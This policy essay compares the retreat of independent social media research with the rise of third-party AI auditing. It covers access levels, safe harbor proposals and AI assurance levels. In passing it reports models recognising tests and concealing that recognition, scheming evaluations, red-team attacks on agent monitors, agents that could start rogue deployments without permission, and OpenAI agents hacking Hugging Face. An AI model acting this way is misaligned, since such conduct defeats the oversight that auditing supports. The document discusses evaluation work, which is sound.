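# What the Retreat of Independent Platform Research Implies for Third-Party AI Auditing

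## Platform research, AI auditing and what they have in common

Independent platform research is the study of social media companies, and of what happens on their services, by academics, nonprofits and journalists who do not work for those companies. For about a decade, they did much of this research with data that the companies provided for free. Third-party AI evaluation and auditing is a newer field that works similarly. Outside groups test the models of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, or check their safety claims.

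The two fields have moved in opposite directions. Between 2021 and 2026, platform researchers lost data access, funding and staff under pressure from companies, litigants and governments. Over the same years, AI companies began to give outside testers access. In December 2026 the White House announced that six companies would hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). People who know both fields disagree about whether the AI testers are simply at an earlier stage of the same process.

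### What platform researchers did

Some of them tracked influence operations, campaigns in which a government or another organized group posts through accounts that hide who runs them. A single post rarely reveals an operation, so researchers need large numbers of posts with their times and account details, preferably from several platforms. They then look for accounts that behave too much alike, such as those that post identical text within minutes of each other, share the same links or were created in the same week.

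Other researchers audited advertising to learn who paid for an ad, whom the advertiser targeted, and whom the platform's delivery system reached. Public posts help little with this, because each ad appears only to the users the system picks. Researchers therefore depend on ad archives that the platforms publish, or on volunteers who install a browser extension that copies the ads they see.

Recommendations are even harder to study because a ranking system builds a different feed for every user, and only the company holds the full record of who saw what. Outsiders approximate that record with test accounts, which they steer toward a topic to see what the system offers next, or with data donation, in which users share their own account histories.

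Most of the bulk data came through an API, which lets software request data from a company's systems under rules the company sets. Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues explain in *Post-Post-API Age* (2025) that companies built APIs mainly for commercial users, and that public-interest research benefited incidentally. They date a "golden age" of access from around 2010 and a first big reversal from 2018, when Facebook restricted its main API after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained users' data through an outside app. Platforms later had another reason to restrict access, because user posts are valuable for training the language models behind chatbots. Even data that a company shares willingly needs checking. In Social Science One, a program that gave academics Facebook data, production errors left half of the dataset missing.

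Mimizuka and colleagues, together with Jackson (2024), in *What the Fate of the Stanford Internet Observatory Means for Disinformation Research*, record most of the main events of the retreat that followed:

- August 2021: Facebook disables the accounts of New York University researchers who study political ads.
- Late 2022: Elon Musk, Twitter's new owner, releases internal company documents, the "Twitter Files", to a few writers.
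- 2023: The House Judiciary Committee, under its Republican chairman Jim Jordan, investigates researchers.
- 2023: Twitter ends free access to its API.
- 2023: The US National Institutes of Health halts a planned $150 million in grants for research on health communication.
- May 2024: Media Matters, a watchdog group that Musk and Republican state attorneys general had taken to court, lays off about a dozen staff.
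- June 2024: News breaks that Stanford University may dismantle its Internet Observatory, which studied online harms and election rumors.
- August 2024: Meta shuts down CrowdTangle, its tool for following public posts on Facebook and Instagram.
- April 2025: The US National Science Foundation cancels grants for research on misinformation.
- December 2025: The US State Department announces visa bans on five Europeans, among them the heads of two groups that study online harms.

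### Testing a model, reviewing the evidence, auditing compliance

People use the word "audit" for almost any outside check on AI, even though these checks differ greatly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes audits from verification and evaluation. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a stated amount of computing power used in training. Evaluation is any activity that measures or analyzes a model, a system or the organization that runs it. An audit is a more formal process in which a qualified party systematically examines a company's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that the company's statements are accurate, that it meets the relevant standards, or both.

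The most common job is testing a model. The evaluator gives the model tasks and scores the results to learn what it can do (its capabilities) or what it tends to do (its propensities, such as a readiness to deceive). The nonprofit METR tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 this way before the model's release and published a summary in September 2026. Completing a dangerous task shows that a model is capable of it, but a model may fail only because the test was too weak. The worst behavior an evaluator finds is therefore a lower bound on the worst the model could do.

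Reviewing a company's safety evidence is closer to refereeing a scientific paper. The company writes its own account of a risk, and an outsider judges whether the evidence supports the conclusion. In the fall of 2026, METR published two such reviews of separate sections of Anthropic's August risk report, one on misalignment in high-stakes settings and the other on automated research and development.

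In a compliance audit, the auditor checks a company against a law, a standard or the company's own commitment and reports a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues compare this with financial auditing. In their comparison, a system card, the report that a company publishes on a new model's properties and risks, corresponds to the financial statement, and the company's safety and security measures correspond to the internal controls that an accountant would test. The Transparency Coalition, in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, uses the same comparison for the auditors it expects to verify AI companies' safety protocols and legal compliance.

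A group that tests models or reviews safety evidence is a third-party evaluator, and one that checks compliance against a stated benchmark is a third-party auditor. One organization can be both, and the border is blurry at present. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues wrote that auditing in their full sense did not yet exist. They proposed four levels of assurance, from a limited check that leans heavily on what the company says up to one that could rule out significant deception by the company, and they counted METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at the lowest level. The two highest were not yet feasible. By September there was still no agreed standard for a rigorous AI audit, as Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

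*Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) describes audits as producing information that others may act on. An audit does not compel them to act. Platform research worked the same way. A researcher could expose a network of fake accounts, but the company decided whether to remove it.

### The main evaluators in late 2026

The field is small enough to list its best-known members.

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a donation-funded nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own.
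- Apollo Research, a public benefit corporation since 2026, tests for scheming, which Apollo Research's *About Apollo* defines as AI systems covertly pursuing misaligned objectives, that is, goals their developers did not intend.
- Transluce is a nonprofit lab that builds automated tools for monitoring AI agents, testing their behavior and interpreting their inner workings.
- SecureBio measures how well models perform on biological tasks that matter for biosecurity, including the hands-on virology knowledge that textbooks tend to leave out.
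- AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, is a think tank for the design and promotion of AI auditing, which the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026 on the principle, as Fortune (2026) put it, that AI companies should not "grade their own homework".
- The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government bodies that have tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before release.

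The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, lists three uses for outside assessments: to build confidence in a company's safety claims, to add independence of method, and to supplement the company's expertise. It recommends them "where appropriate", which leaves the company to judge when that is.

### Levels of access

How much an evaluator can find out depends on how much access the company gives it. With black-box access, the evaluator can only query a model and read its answers. Gray-box access also lets it see some of the model's internal workings, and white-box access lets it see all of them. These include the model's weights, which are set during training, and its activations, which change with each input.

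| Level | What the outsider can use | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | The released model, on the same terms as any customer | Anything before release; abilities that the safety filters hide |
| API (black-box) | Questions and answers in bulk, sometimes before release or with safeguards reduced | The model's internal workings |
| Model internals (gray- and white-box) | From output probabilities and some activations up to the full weights | How the company trains, monitors and uses the model |
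| Internal documents and staff | Training details, logs, internal test results, interviews | Certainty that the company has shown everything relevant |

The boundaries vary by author. Brundage and colleagues count a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, as gray-box material. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sometimes includes it in black-box access. The paper also treats time as a separate dimension. An evaluator with excellent access but only four days to use it will find little. Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

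Black-box testing was still the norm at the start of 2026, but it is losing some of its value. One reason, according to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), is evaluation awareness, which means that models increasingly distinguish a test from real use and adjust their behavior. Krywko reports that Transluce found in August that models gave more cautious answers to people they took for employees of AI labs, when the task stayed the same and only the user's apparent identity changed. The effects were small on average, but newer models no longer reveal in their visible reasoning that they have recognized the person.

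Access has deepened over the year, at least for a few favored groups. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each supplied their most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought, and non-public information on how they used and monitored AI internally. A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and later in the year a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, did the same at OpenAI. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed going further with embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access close to that of an employee. Apollo Research argued the same month that only this arrangement makes external testing meaningful, because some recent failures arose long before a finished model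 existed to test.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that documents alone are close to useless and that auditors mainly need access to people. He also worries that an auditor who has a desk in the building and drinks with the staff on Fridays will find it harder to criticize them. The deepest level of access therefore carries a risk to independence that researchers downloading public tweets did not face.

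### Four things both kinds of work depend on

Platform researchers and AI evaluators both need access, legal safety, money and political standing. The comparison has to be tested on each of these separately, because a group can be secure in one and vulnerable in another. The four also affect one another. A lawsuit that fails in court still costs money to fight, and a congressional inquiry can frighten a university that no court has ever acted against.

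On access, Mimizuka and colleagues borrow the phrase "independence by permission" from an analysis of Meta's research partnerships around the 2020 US election. Scholars whom Meta did not pay still needed its consent to get the data. Brundage and colleagues describe AI evaluators as similarly dependent on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. AI evaluators are worse off in one respect. Anyone can read a public post, but a chatbot's answers go only to the user who asked, so even the shallowest study requires an account that the company can close, as Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) points out.

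Legal safety means being able to do the work and publish it without ruinous risk. According to Jackson, only a dozen or so prominent disinformation researchers had faced lawsuits by mid-2024, yet some academics held back finished papers after their universities warned that they might not pay the legal costs. For AI researchers, the immediate risk comes from the terms of service that every user accepts. The Stanford HAI team examined the policies of seven leading developers and found that none comprehensively protected good-faith research, meaning work that aims to find flaws or inform the public without doing harm. Some terms prohibited techniques that safety tests require, such as bypassing a model's safeguards.

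Neither field has had a dependable source of money. Jackson found that government funders were more easily scared off than private foundations, whose support held up better than researchers had feared. AI evaluators also rely heavily on foundations and individual donors. A proposal in Tech Policy Press called such philanthropy "unpredictable and insufficient" and suggested a common fund paid for by the AI companies. METR takes no payment from AI companies but uses large amounts of free model access from them, so the distinction between money and access is less clear than it looks.

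Political standing is the hardest of the four to measure. It depends on whether people in power treat the work as a public service or a hostile act, and that can change while the work stays the same. The partnerships on election and pandemic rumors that gave Stanford's observatory its high profile also made it a target for conservative activists and lawmakers. AI evaluators are in favor for now. METR and Apollo Research both testified to the US Senate on September 30, 2026, and two months later the White House was setting companies a deadline to hire auditors.

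## The view that AI auditors face the same fate

Twenty-three researchers in machine learning, security and law published *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), a paper on outside testing of AI models, in March 2024. They meant its section "Avoiding the Fate of Social Media Platforms" as a warning. They wrote that AI companies still had the chance to protect good-faith research before their systems did as much harm as social media had.

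An open letter with the same message eventually drew more than 350 signatures. DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) names Renée DiResta of the Stanford Internet Observatory and the journalist Julia Angwin among the early signers. Three months later, news broke that Stanford might dismantle the observatory.

The remedy also came from the platform debate. In 2022 Alex Abdo and colleagues at the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, proposed a safe harbor that would protect people who study social media in good faith from lawsuits. Eight of the AI paper's authors later argued for a similar shield for AI research on the institute's blog. The institute has since taken up AI itself. In July 2026 it filed a court brief defending a California law that requires developers to disclose information about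 their training data (Knight First Amendment Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). Abdo and Stephany Kim were among the lawyers on the brief. Kim said in the institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* that the companies "shouldn't also be the ones deciding what the public gets to know about them".

### The argument in four steps

Longpre and colleagues do not number their premises, but the argument comes down to this:

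1. Access depends on the company's permission. Its terms of service let it close a researcher's account without a reason or an appeal, and it chooses who joins its researcher access program.
2. Findings can hurt the company. By keeping researchers out, it can avoid bad headlines and lawsuits.
3. No law reliably shields the researcher. The US Justice Department has said since 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research, but that does not stop a company from suing, and it may not cover research on, say, a model's biases.
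4. The company will therefore restrict access once outside findings start to cost it something.

The first three steps show only that a company could cut researchers off. To conclude that it will, the argument relies on what platforms did in a similar position. According to the paper, social media companies used their terms of service to control access even to public posts and to limit bad publicity. The argument also assumes that a company loses little when researchers leave. The paper itself gives a reason to doubt this, since outside testers find flaws that a company's own staff missed, often before those flaws do serious harm.

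The authors are inconsistent about the companies' motives. In the paper, they write that the terms restrict safety research "inadvertently", because companies wrote them to stop malicious users. Three months later, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) write more harshly that companies discourage such research "by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers" who demonstrate flaws. If the harm to research is a side effect, a company that hears about it can write an exemption and lose very little. If the company wants to avoid the findings, it will resist granting an exemption and readily withdraw one.

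Open models are an exception to this argument. Meta let anyone download the weights of its Llama models, so researchers could test them on their own computers without an account that Meta could suspend. Longpre and colleagues found that much of the outside testing they knew of concentrated on Llama for this reason. Even so, Llama 2's license ended a user's right to the model if its outputs became part of intellectual property litigation.

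### Why AI may be the harder case

Longpre and colleagues conclude that AI developers have more control over who studies them than earlier technology companies had, because chatbots require accounts and their answers are private. When a platform closed its API, researchers could still read public posts or recruit volunteers. If an AI company closes a tester's account, the tester cannot keep testing the company's models without borrowing a colleague's account.

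Testers also know less about the system they are studying. Developers often do not disclose a model's architecture, size or training data. When a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, an outsider may be unable to tell whether the model declined, a separate filter blocked the question or the interface cut off the answer. The company can also change or retire the model during a study, after which nobody can repeat the result.

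Nor do outsiders know much about how people use these systems. Out of 13 companies, none gave detailed statistics on how much people used its flagship model, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a scorecard of what AI developers disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to just under 41. That looks like a retreat, but the index team had replaced 55 of the 100 questions and made others stricter, so the two numbers are not comparable. The drop in cooperation is easier to interpret. Seven companies submitted reports, down from 14 the year before. (Several authors of the safe harbor paper also wrote the index's first edition, so the two are not independent witnesses.)

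### What testers told the authors

Longpre and colleagues also report that, to their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each already suspended researchers' accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity.

The one case they describe involves a co-author, the artist Reid Southen. Southen and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reported that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the suspensions soon cost him hundreds of dollars, and its bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts. Midjourney also added a threat to its terms for users who knowingly infringe copyright and cost the company money: "we're going to come find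 You and collect that money from You".

Most of the effects they report are less visible:

- **Delay.** A suspension also stops a researcher's other work on the same model, so many wait to see what happens to whoever goes first and then copy whatever the company tolerated.
- **Private disclosure.** Without clear rules on publication, some share a flaw only with close contacts, or publish late. This happens most with the most sensitive findings.
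- **Safer topics.** Researchers may test text instead of more shocking images, or mild attacks instead of dangerous ones.
- **Favoritism.** The authors report a "strong impression" that knowing someone at OpenAI helped applicants get into its access programs. Others never got an answer.

In a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre mentioned another fear, that upsetting a company may hurt researchers' chances of getting a job there.

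All the evidence for these effects comes from informal discussions among the authors and colleagues who do this kind of testing, not from a survey or count, and the authors were arguing for a remedy. They admit that the sample is skewed because it leaves out people who never started for lack of access or fear of the consequences. That omission probably makes deterrence look smaller than it was. They also write that OpenAI's enforcement was "often lax" while many researchers remained nervous about testing its models. Some of the deterrence therefore came from what the terms allowed the company to do, not from actual enforcement.

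The paper also covers only people who test released models on their own initiative. It leaves out invited evaluators such as METR, which work under an agreement before release. Invited evaluators have less reason to fear a ban for breaking the terms of service, but they depend even more on being invited back.

### Do platforms close up as they add AI?

*The Accountability Paradox* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) goes further, arguing that as platforms rely more on AI to moderate and recommend content, they restrict the access that outsiders need to check it. If using AI leads to secrecy in this way, companies that sell only AI should be the most secretive.

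The study compares X (formerly Twitter), Reddit, TikTok and Meta from 2018 to 2024. It also scores 19 large services against eight provisions on researcher access in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. On each provision, a service earns 100 points for full compliance, fewer for partial compliance and none if it has done nothing. It loses 25 points if its policy contradicts the law. Two people scored each service separately and agreed 78% of the time, a respectable rate for this kind of work. Social media services averaged 32%, search engines 45% and app stores 12%, and no service complied fully.

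These scores measure how open the services were but don't show why. To explain the cause, Burnat and Davidson use a table that pairs each of eight AI launches with an access restriction that they say came at the same time or within six months, a pattern they call "confirmed".

The table cannot support that claim. It dates events only by year, so a reader cannot check the gaps between them or even their order. One pair is in the wrong order, since Twitter ended free API access in early 2023, months before the Grok chatbot existed. Three of the eight listed restrictions did not reduce access. One is TikTok's lack of a research API in 2019, when it had never had one. The other two are new programs, Twitter's academic track of 2021 and TikTok's research API of 2023, which the table includes because they were limited. Two more entries are the announcement and completion of the same shutdown, Meta's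 closure of CrowdTangle.

Even a table without errors would not settle whether AI features led platforms to restrict access. Large platforms launch AI features so often that almost any restriction will fall within six months of one. A fair test would also count the launches that no restriction followed, and compare platforms that used a lot of AI with similar ones that used little. The restrictions may also have had other causes. Meta's 2018 restrictions followed the Cambridge Analytica scandal, as noted in the table. Reddit began charging for data in 2023 and later licensed its posts to OpenAI. AI mattered there because AI developers would pay for the data, not because Reddit was hiding its own AI from scrutiny.

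The comparison between researchers and paying partners is stronger. X closed its academic track in 2023 and sent researchers to its standard paid tiers, which charged up to $5,000 a month for a million posts, while commercial partners could get the full stream. Burnat and Davidson argue that privacy cannot explain this difference, since a business partner can misuse personal data as easily as a university can. They acknowledge that platforms would dispute some of their judgments, but the difference in access supports the simpler claim that companies give access to whoever is worth most to them. That claim is close to what Longpre and colleagues fear about AI, and it does not depend on AI having caused the restrictions.

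### What companies have changed since 2024

Some AI companies have moved toward what the 2024 paper proposed. OpenAI did so before publication, after reading a draft. The table compares the policies that Longpre and colleagues recorded with later ones reported by Stanford HAI, the 2025 transparency index and CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

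| Company | Early 2024 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Extends its legal protection from security research to some academic work on model safety | February 2025: covers "model issues research" and, in limited cases, academic safety research |
| Anthropic | Protects security research only, and alone decides what counts as good faith | Pays for new universal jailbreaks (tricks that defeat a model's safeguards) in areas such as biological weapons; as of January 2026, asks researchers to coordinate the timing of disclosure |
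| Meta | Protects security research only, and alone decides what counts as good faith | February 2025: still decides alone |
| Midjourney | Offers no protection | 2025: scores zero on a group of questions that covers bug bounties, disclosure rules and legal protection |

In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programs where firms pay outsiders to report flaws, published a standard promise that any company can adopt to give AI research legal protection (HackerOne, 2026). CyberScoop noted at the time that OpenAI and Anthropic generally kept tighter control of their programs. OpenAI commissions outside testers from a network it selects, some for as little as five to ten hours a year.

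The changes count somewhat against the pessimists, because at least one company responded to criticism by protecting its critics a little better. But the new protection and prize money are mostly for people who report security flaws and dangerous jailbreaks, which a company wants to know about anyway. The Midjourney dispute was about copyright, where a finding can help someone sue the company.

All of these policies are voluntary, and the platforms had voluntary programs too. Longpre and colleagues outlined how researchers might register their projects in advance to avoid suspension, and they based the idea partly on Twitter's 2021 research API, which Twitter had already shut down by the time they wrote.

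### What would count against the view

More access for AI auditors would not be enough to disprove this view. Platform researchers also had years of growing access before the first big reversal in 2018, and pessimists predict a reversal for auditors only after a finding hurts an AI company. Both optimists and pessimists would therefore expect the deeper access that METR and a few others gained in 2026.

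The best evidence against this view would be a company that suffered real damage from an outside evaluator's finding, such as a delayed launch, lost customers or a lawsuit, and then gave that evaluator equal access to its next model and the same freedom to publish. A single case could be due to luck or good public relations, but those would be unlikely to explain several cases at different companies.

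A company could also give up some of its control by letting universities or nonprofits decide who gets access, as Longpre and colleagues proposed. The University of Michigan has served as a similar intermediary for Meta's social media data. The proposal would be tested when an intermediary approved a researcher whom the company would have refused.

Figures on suspensions would help show why companies impose these restrictions. If companies suspended people who extracted dangerous material, regardless of what they planned to publish, and quickly restored researchers who appealed, the restrictions would look like ordinary protection against misuse. If harmless but embarrassing work led to suspensions just as often, the pessimists would have a much stronger case than they do now.

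People who hold this view could also make their prediction easier to test by giving it a date. Without one, they can respond to every year of good relations between auditors and AI companies by saying that the first painful finding hasn't come yet.

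## The view that AI auditing rests on firmer ground

Optimists reject the pessimists' assumption that a company loses little when outsiders stop studying it. They argue that hardly anyone needed platform research to do business, whereas insurers, business customers, security agencies and the AI companies themselves all have practical reasons to want AI systems checked, so a company that shut out its auditors would have to justify the decision to all of them.

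### Who would need an audit

Brundage and colleagues make this case in detail in AVERI's founding paper. A bank that wants to build on an AI model can't easily tell a careful developer from a careless one, because both say they test thoroughly. The careful developer pays for that testing but gains no advantage from it, a problem economists call adverse selection. A credible audit lets the bank tell the two apart. Brundage and colleagues predict that audited developers will win more contracts, especially with governments and regulated industries, and that competitors will then want audits too.

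Audits could also help in court. The legal standard of care for deploying AI is unsettled, so a decision that seems reasonable today may look negligent after an accident. An audit gives the firm evidence from before the accident. Insurers need similar evidence to set premiums. According to the paper, early cyber insurance struggled until standardized security assessments supplied enough data.

Platform research had no comparable market. Journalists, election officials and the platforms' own staff used its findings, but advertisers did not need a study of fake accounts to buy ads.

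Some of the people predicting this demand would benefit from it. The paper has co-authors from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the AI Underwriting Company, which has proposed an insurance standard for AI.

### What each level of audit can establish

An audit is worth only as much to these customers as the mistakes and deceptions it can rule out. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each of which rules out more than the one below it. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

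| Level | Time and cost | Access | Example of a conclusion | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | API access to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; some documents and interviews | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment |
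| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Gray-box access, safety documents, samples of training logs, interviews across departments | The company's own test results hold up, and it followed its release rules | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, training data, authority to examine any decision | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring tools |
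| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of the above, plus surprise inspections and hardware that can prove what it ran | The company is keeping to agreed restrictions, even assuming it would cheat if it could | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

At AAL-2, auditors rerun some of the company's tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use. This can expose sloppy work and cherry-picked results, but the auditors have to assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. At AAL-3 and above, someone other than the company has to pay for the audit.

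The authors also want auditors to examine whole companies, because an auditor who assesses one system correctly can still misjudge the company's overall risk. A company may have strong safeguards on its public chatbot while its staff use a riskier model internally, or it may secure its API but leave the model's weights easy to steal.

In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon. Price is unlikely to be the main obstacle. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, a million-dollar audit would cost 0.2% of that.

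Access is harder to arrange. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* describes a pilot that AVERI and Google published in August 2026. AVERI tested a small Gemini model inside an encrypted computing environment to hide the questions from Google and the weights from AVERI. The separation was incomplete, because AVERI could not inspect all the code and Google's services helped verify that the environment was secure. Google received a confidential report, and the public got no safety score.

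### What older audit professions suggest

Other industries offer some support for the demand argument. Manufacturers pay testing organizations such as Underwriters Laboratories to certify their products when customers avoid uncertified ones. Aviation leaders thought their industry could not grow without safety standards, so they backed the 1926 US law that introduced certification. Companies hire outside penetration testers to break into their systems and then work with them to fix the weaknesses they find. Financial auditors routinely see records that their clients would never publish.

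But customer demand for audits does not make auditors independent. A company that needs a certificate to win business wants a favorable one, so it has a reason to choose a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what happens when auditors depend on a few large clients. There are only a handful of leading AI companies, so AI auditors could easily end up in the same position. Brundage and colleagues also cite the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX as a warning against letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work.

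Demand also did not always produce strict checks before a disaster. Drug buyers had good reason to want safe medicine, but approval before sale became mandatory only after Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937.

### How much demand exists so far

The evidence that insurers and customers demand AI audits is thin, and much of the change in insurance in 2026 weakens the optimists' case. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that AI exclusions are spreading through general and professional liability policies. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) quotes Erin Kenneally saying that most companies haven't bought AI-specific policies. Kenneally has a commercial interest in this gap because her new company aims to give insurers evidence for pricing AI risk. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes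 a market split on coverage, with no clear standard yet.

An insurer that refuses to cover AI has no need for an audit. Exclusions could still create demand for audits later, if companies that lose coverage buy specialized policies and the insurers selling them ask for evidence first. The AI Underwriting Company's proposed standard would let insurers offer better terms to businesses that use audited models. Even then, Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to work mainly for everyday harms from AI products. They think it is less suited to the deeper uncertainties of developing frontier models, which include the loss-of-control risks that METR studies.

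The paper recommends that governments require audits before they buy AI for sensitive uses such as health and defense. It concedes that some developers don't sell to governments, and that a few, such as Safe Superintelligence, put little priority on selling to anyone yet.

The best evidence for this view comes from governments and AI companies. The British and American institutes have found problems before release that developers then fixed. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. That is a lot for such a small field, but half of the money would come from a company under evaluation, and Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026)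 reported that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better.

The firmest future demand for AI audits comes from politics. AI companies have promised under the White House Accord to use outside auditors, and an Illinois law will require large developers to commission audits from 2028. This demand may last, but it depends on political support, which platform researchers lost.

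### Whether the companies' reasons would survive bad news

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives public accountability as a reason for inviting outsiders. Some safety information is commercially sensitive or could help criminals, so Anthropic lets evaluators see it and report their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues add that an audit can help the company win customers and can catch a flaw before it causes an expensive accident.

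Some of these reasons would hold even after a damaging finding. A company would still want to know about a serious flaw, but it could learn about it from a confidential report like the one AVERI gave Google. The commercial reasons would become reasons against an audit, because a bad public report can drive customers away and help people who sue. A company would accept that risk only if refusing an audit looked even worse, which requires customers or governments to insist on audits.

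So far, AI companies have kept inviting METR to work with them despite its criticism. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists at least a dozen partnerships on OpenAI and Anthropic models since March 2023. In May 2026 METR (2026) published a review of the research-automation section of an Anthropic risk report. The review found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk. Five months later Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. This counts against the simplest version of the pessimists' prediction. However, METR had criticized an argument, and criticism of that kind is unlikely to reduce a company's sales much.

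METR's pilot assessment of four companies in February and March reached a more alarming conclusion. It found that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but that the agents could not make these deployments very hard to stop. The companies had no right to veto the report, but any of them could have left the pilot without METR revealing it. METR acknowledged that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It wrote that its need for good working relationships had influenced its decisions.

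Companies have also limited what evaluators can examine or publish. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers. Krywko reported that Anthropic's chief executive has promised not to redact a finding just because it is unfavorable, but readers cannot check this without seeing the redacted evidence.

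OpenAI invited outside scrutiny after its agents had caused damage. In August METR published a review of an incident in which the agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The three reviewers spent six days at OpenAI and used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct the agents' message board. According to MINT Research, the agreed scope excluded how the behavior had arisen in training. The reviewers could therefore explain much of what happened, but not what OpenAI might have done earlier to prevent it.

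### Whether safety testing is less partisan

Optimists can also argue that testing for dangerous abilities is less political than judging speech. Testers can check whether code breaks into a computer, and neither party wants terrorists to have better biological weapons. Testing a model also doesn't involve labeling voters' posts as false. Outside audits currently have support from both parties, including the Republican White House and the Democratic governor of Illinois. Brundage and colleagues add that politically motivated investigations are less likely if the work is spread among private auditors than if the government does it all.

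This argument applies to only part of what they want auditors to do. Their list of risks includes large-scale disinformation and emotional dependence on chatbots. An auditor who judges whether a company does enough about disinformation joins much the same dispute that hurt platform researchers. Even technical tests leave room for political disagreement, because a test can show that a model helps with cyberattacks but not how much risk should delay a release. In its October assessment, METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

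The history of platform research also suggests that a nonpartisan subject gives limited protection. The Stanford Internet Observatory studied covert campaigns linked to Russia, China and Iran, and some run by contractors linked to the Pentagon, but critics still attacked its contacts with government. Sarah Rogers, a senior State Department official, accused the department's former Global Engagement Center, which countered foreign propaganda, of "censorship-by-proxy" in the 2020 election. DiResta, in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, replies that the center sent the observatory's election project 15 relevant tips, 13 of which mentioned foreign state media. The project considered nine worth passing to a platform, and DiResta says none of the tips included a request for censorship. DiResta helped run the project, so she is defending her own work. AI evaluators who work with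 government institutes could face similar accusations, whatever they test.

### What influence research lost before it returned to favor

DiResta's essay also offers evidence that political standing can recover. In 2026 X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese fake accounts, including 200 that posted about American AI and energy policy. Rogers praised the exposure. Five days after Rogers leaked documents to discredit the old center, a State Department contractor advertised for researchers to analyze foreign propaganda, map networks of fake accounts and work with academics. These events show officials wanting work they had recently condemned, though they don't amount to a full recovery.

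Researchers' standing had also collapsed quickly. In October 2022, the day before Musk bought it, Twitter gave researchers data on six Chinese and Iranian networks that had targeted the US midterm elections. The observatory and a partner found that 84% of the networks' roughly 706,000 tweets had received no likes. Musk shared a post promoting the analysis. DiResta writes that such cooperation had become "radioactive" within months.

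By the time officials showed interest again, the old system for checking a platform's claims no longer existed. Platforms had often given outsiders the data behind a takedown, and from 2019 to 2024 the observatory published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence campaigns. X did not say what the other 199,800 accounts had done or whether anyone had noticed them. A Clemson University researcher had to reconstruct some of the activity and found that it had essentially no audience. Politicians were already talking as if all 200,000 accounts had campaigned against data centers. Platforms also seemed to share less with each other. OpenAI had described what looked like part of the same network almost three months before X's announcement.

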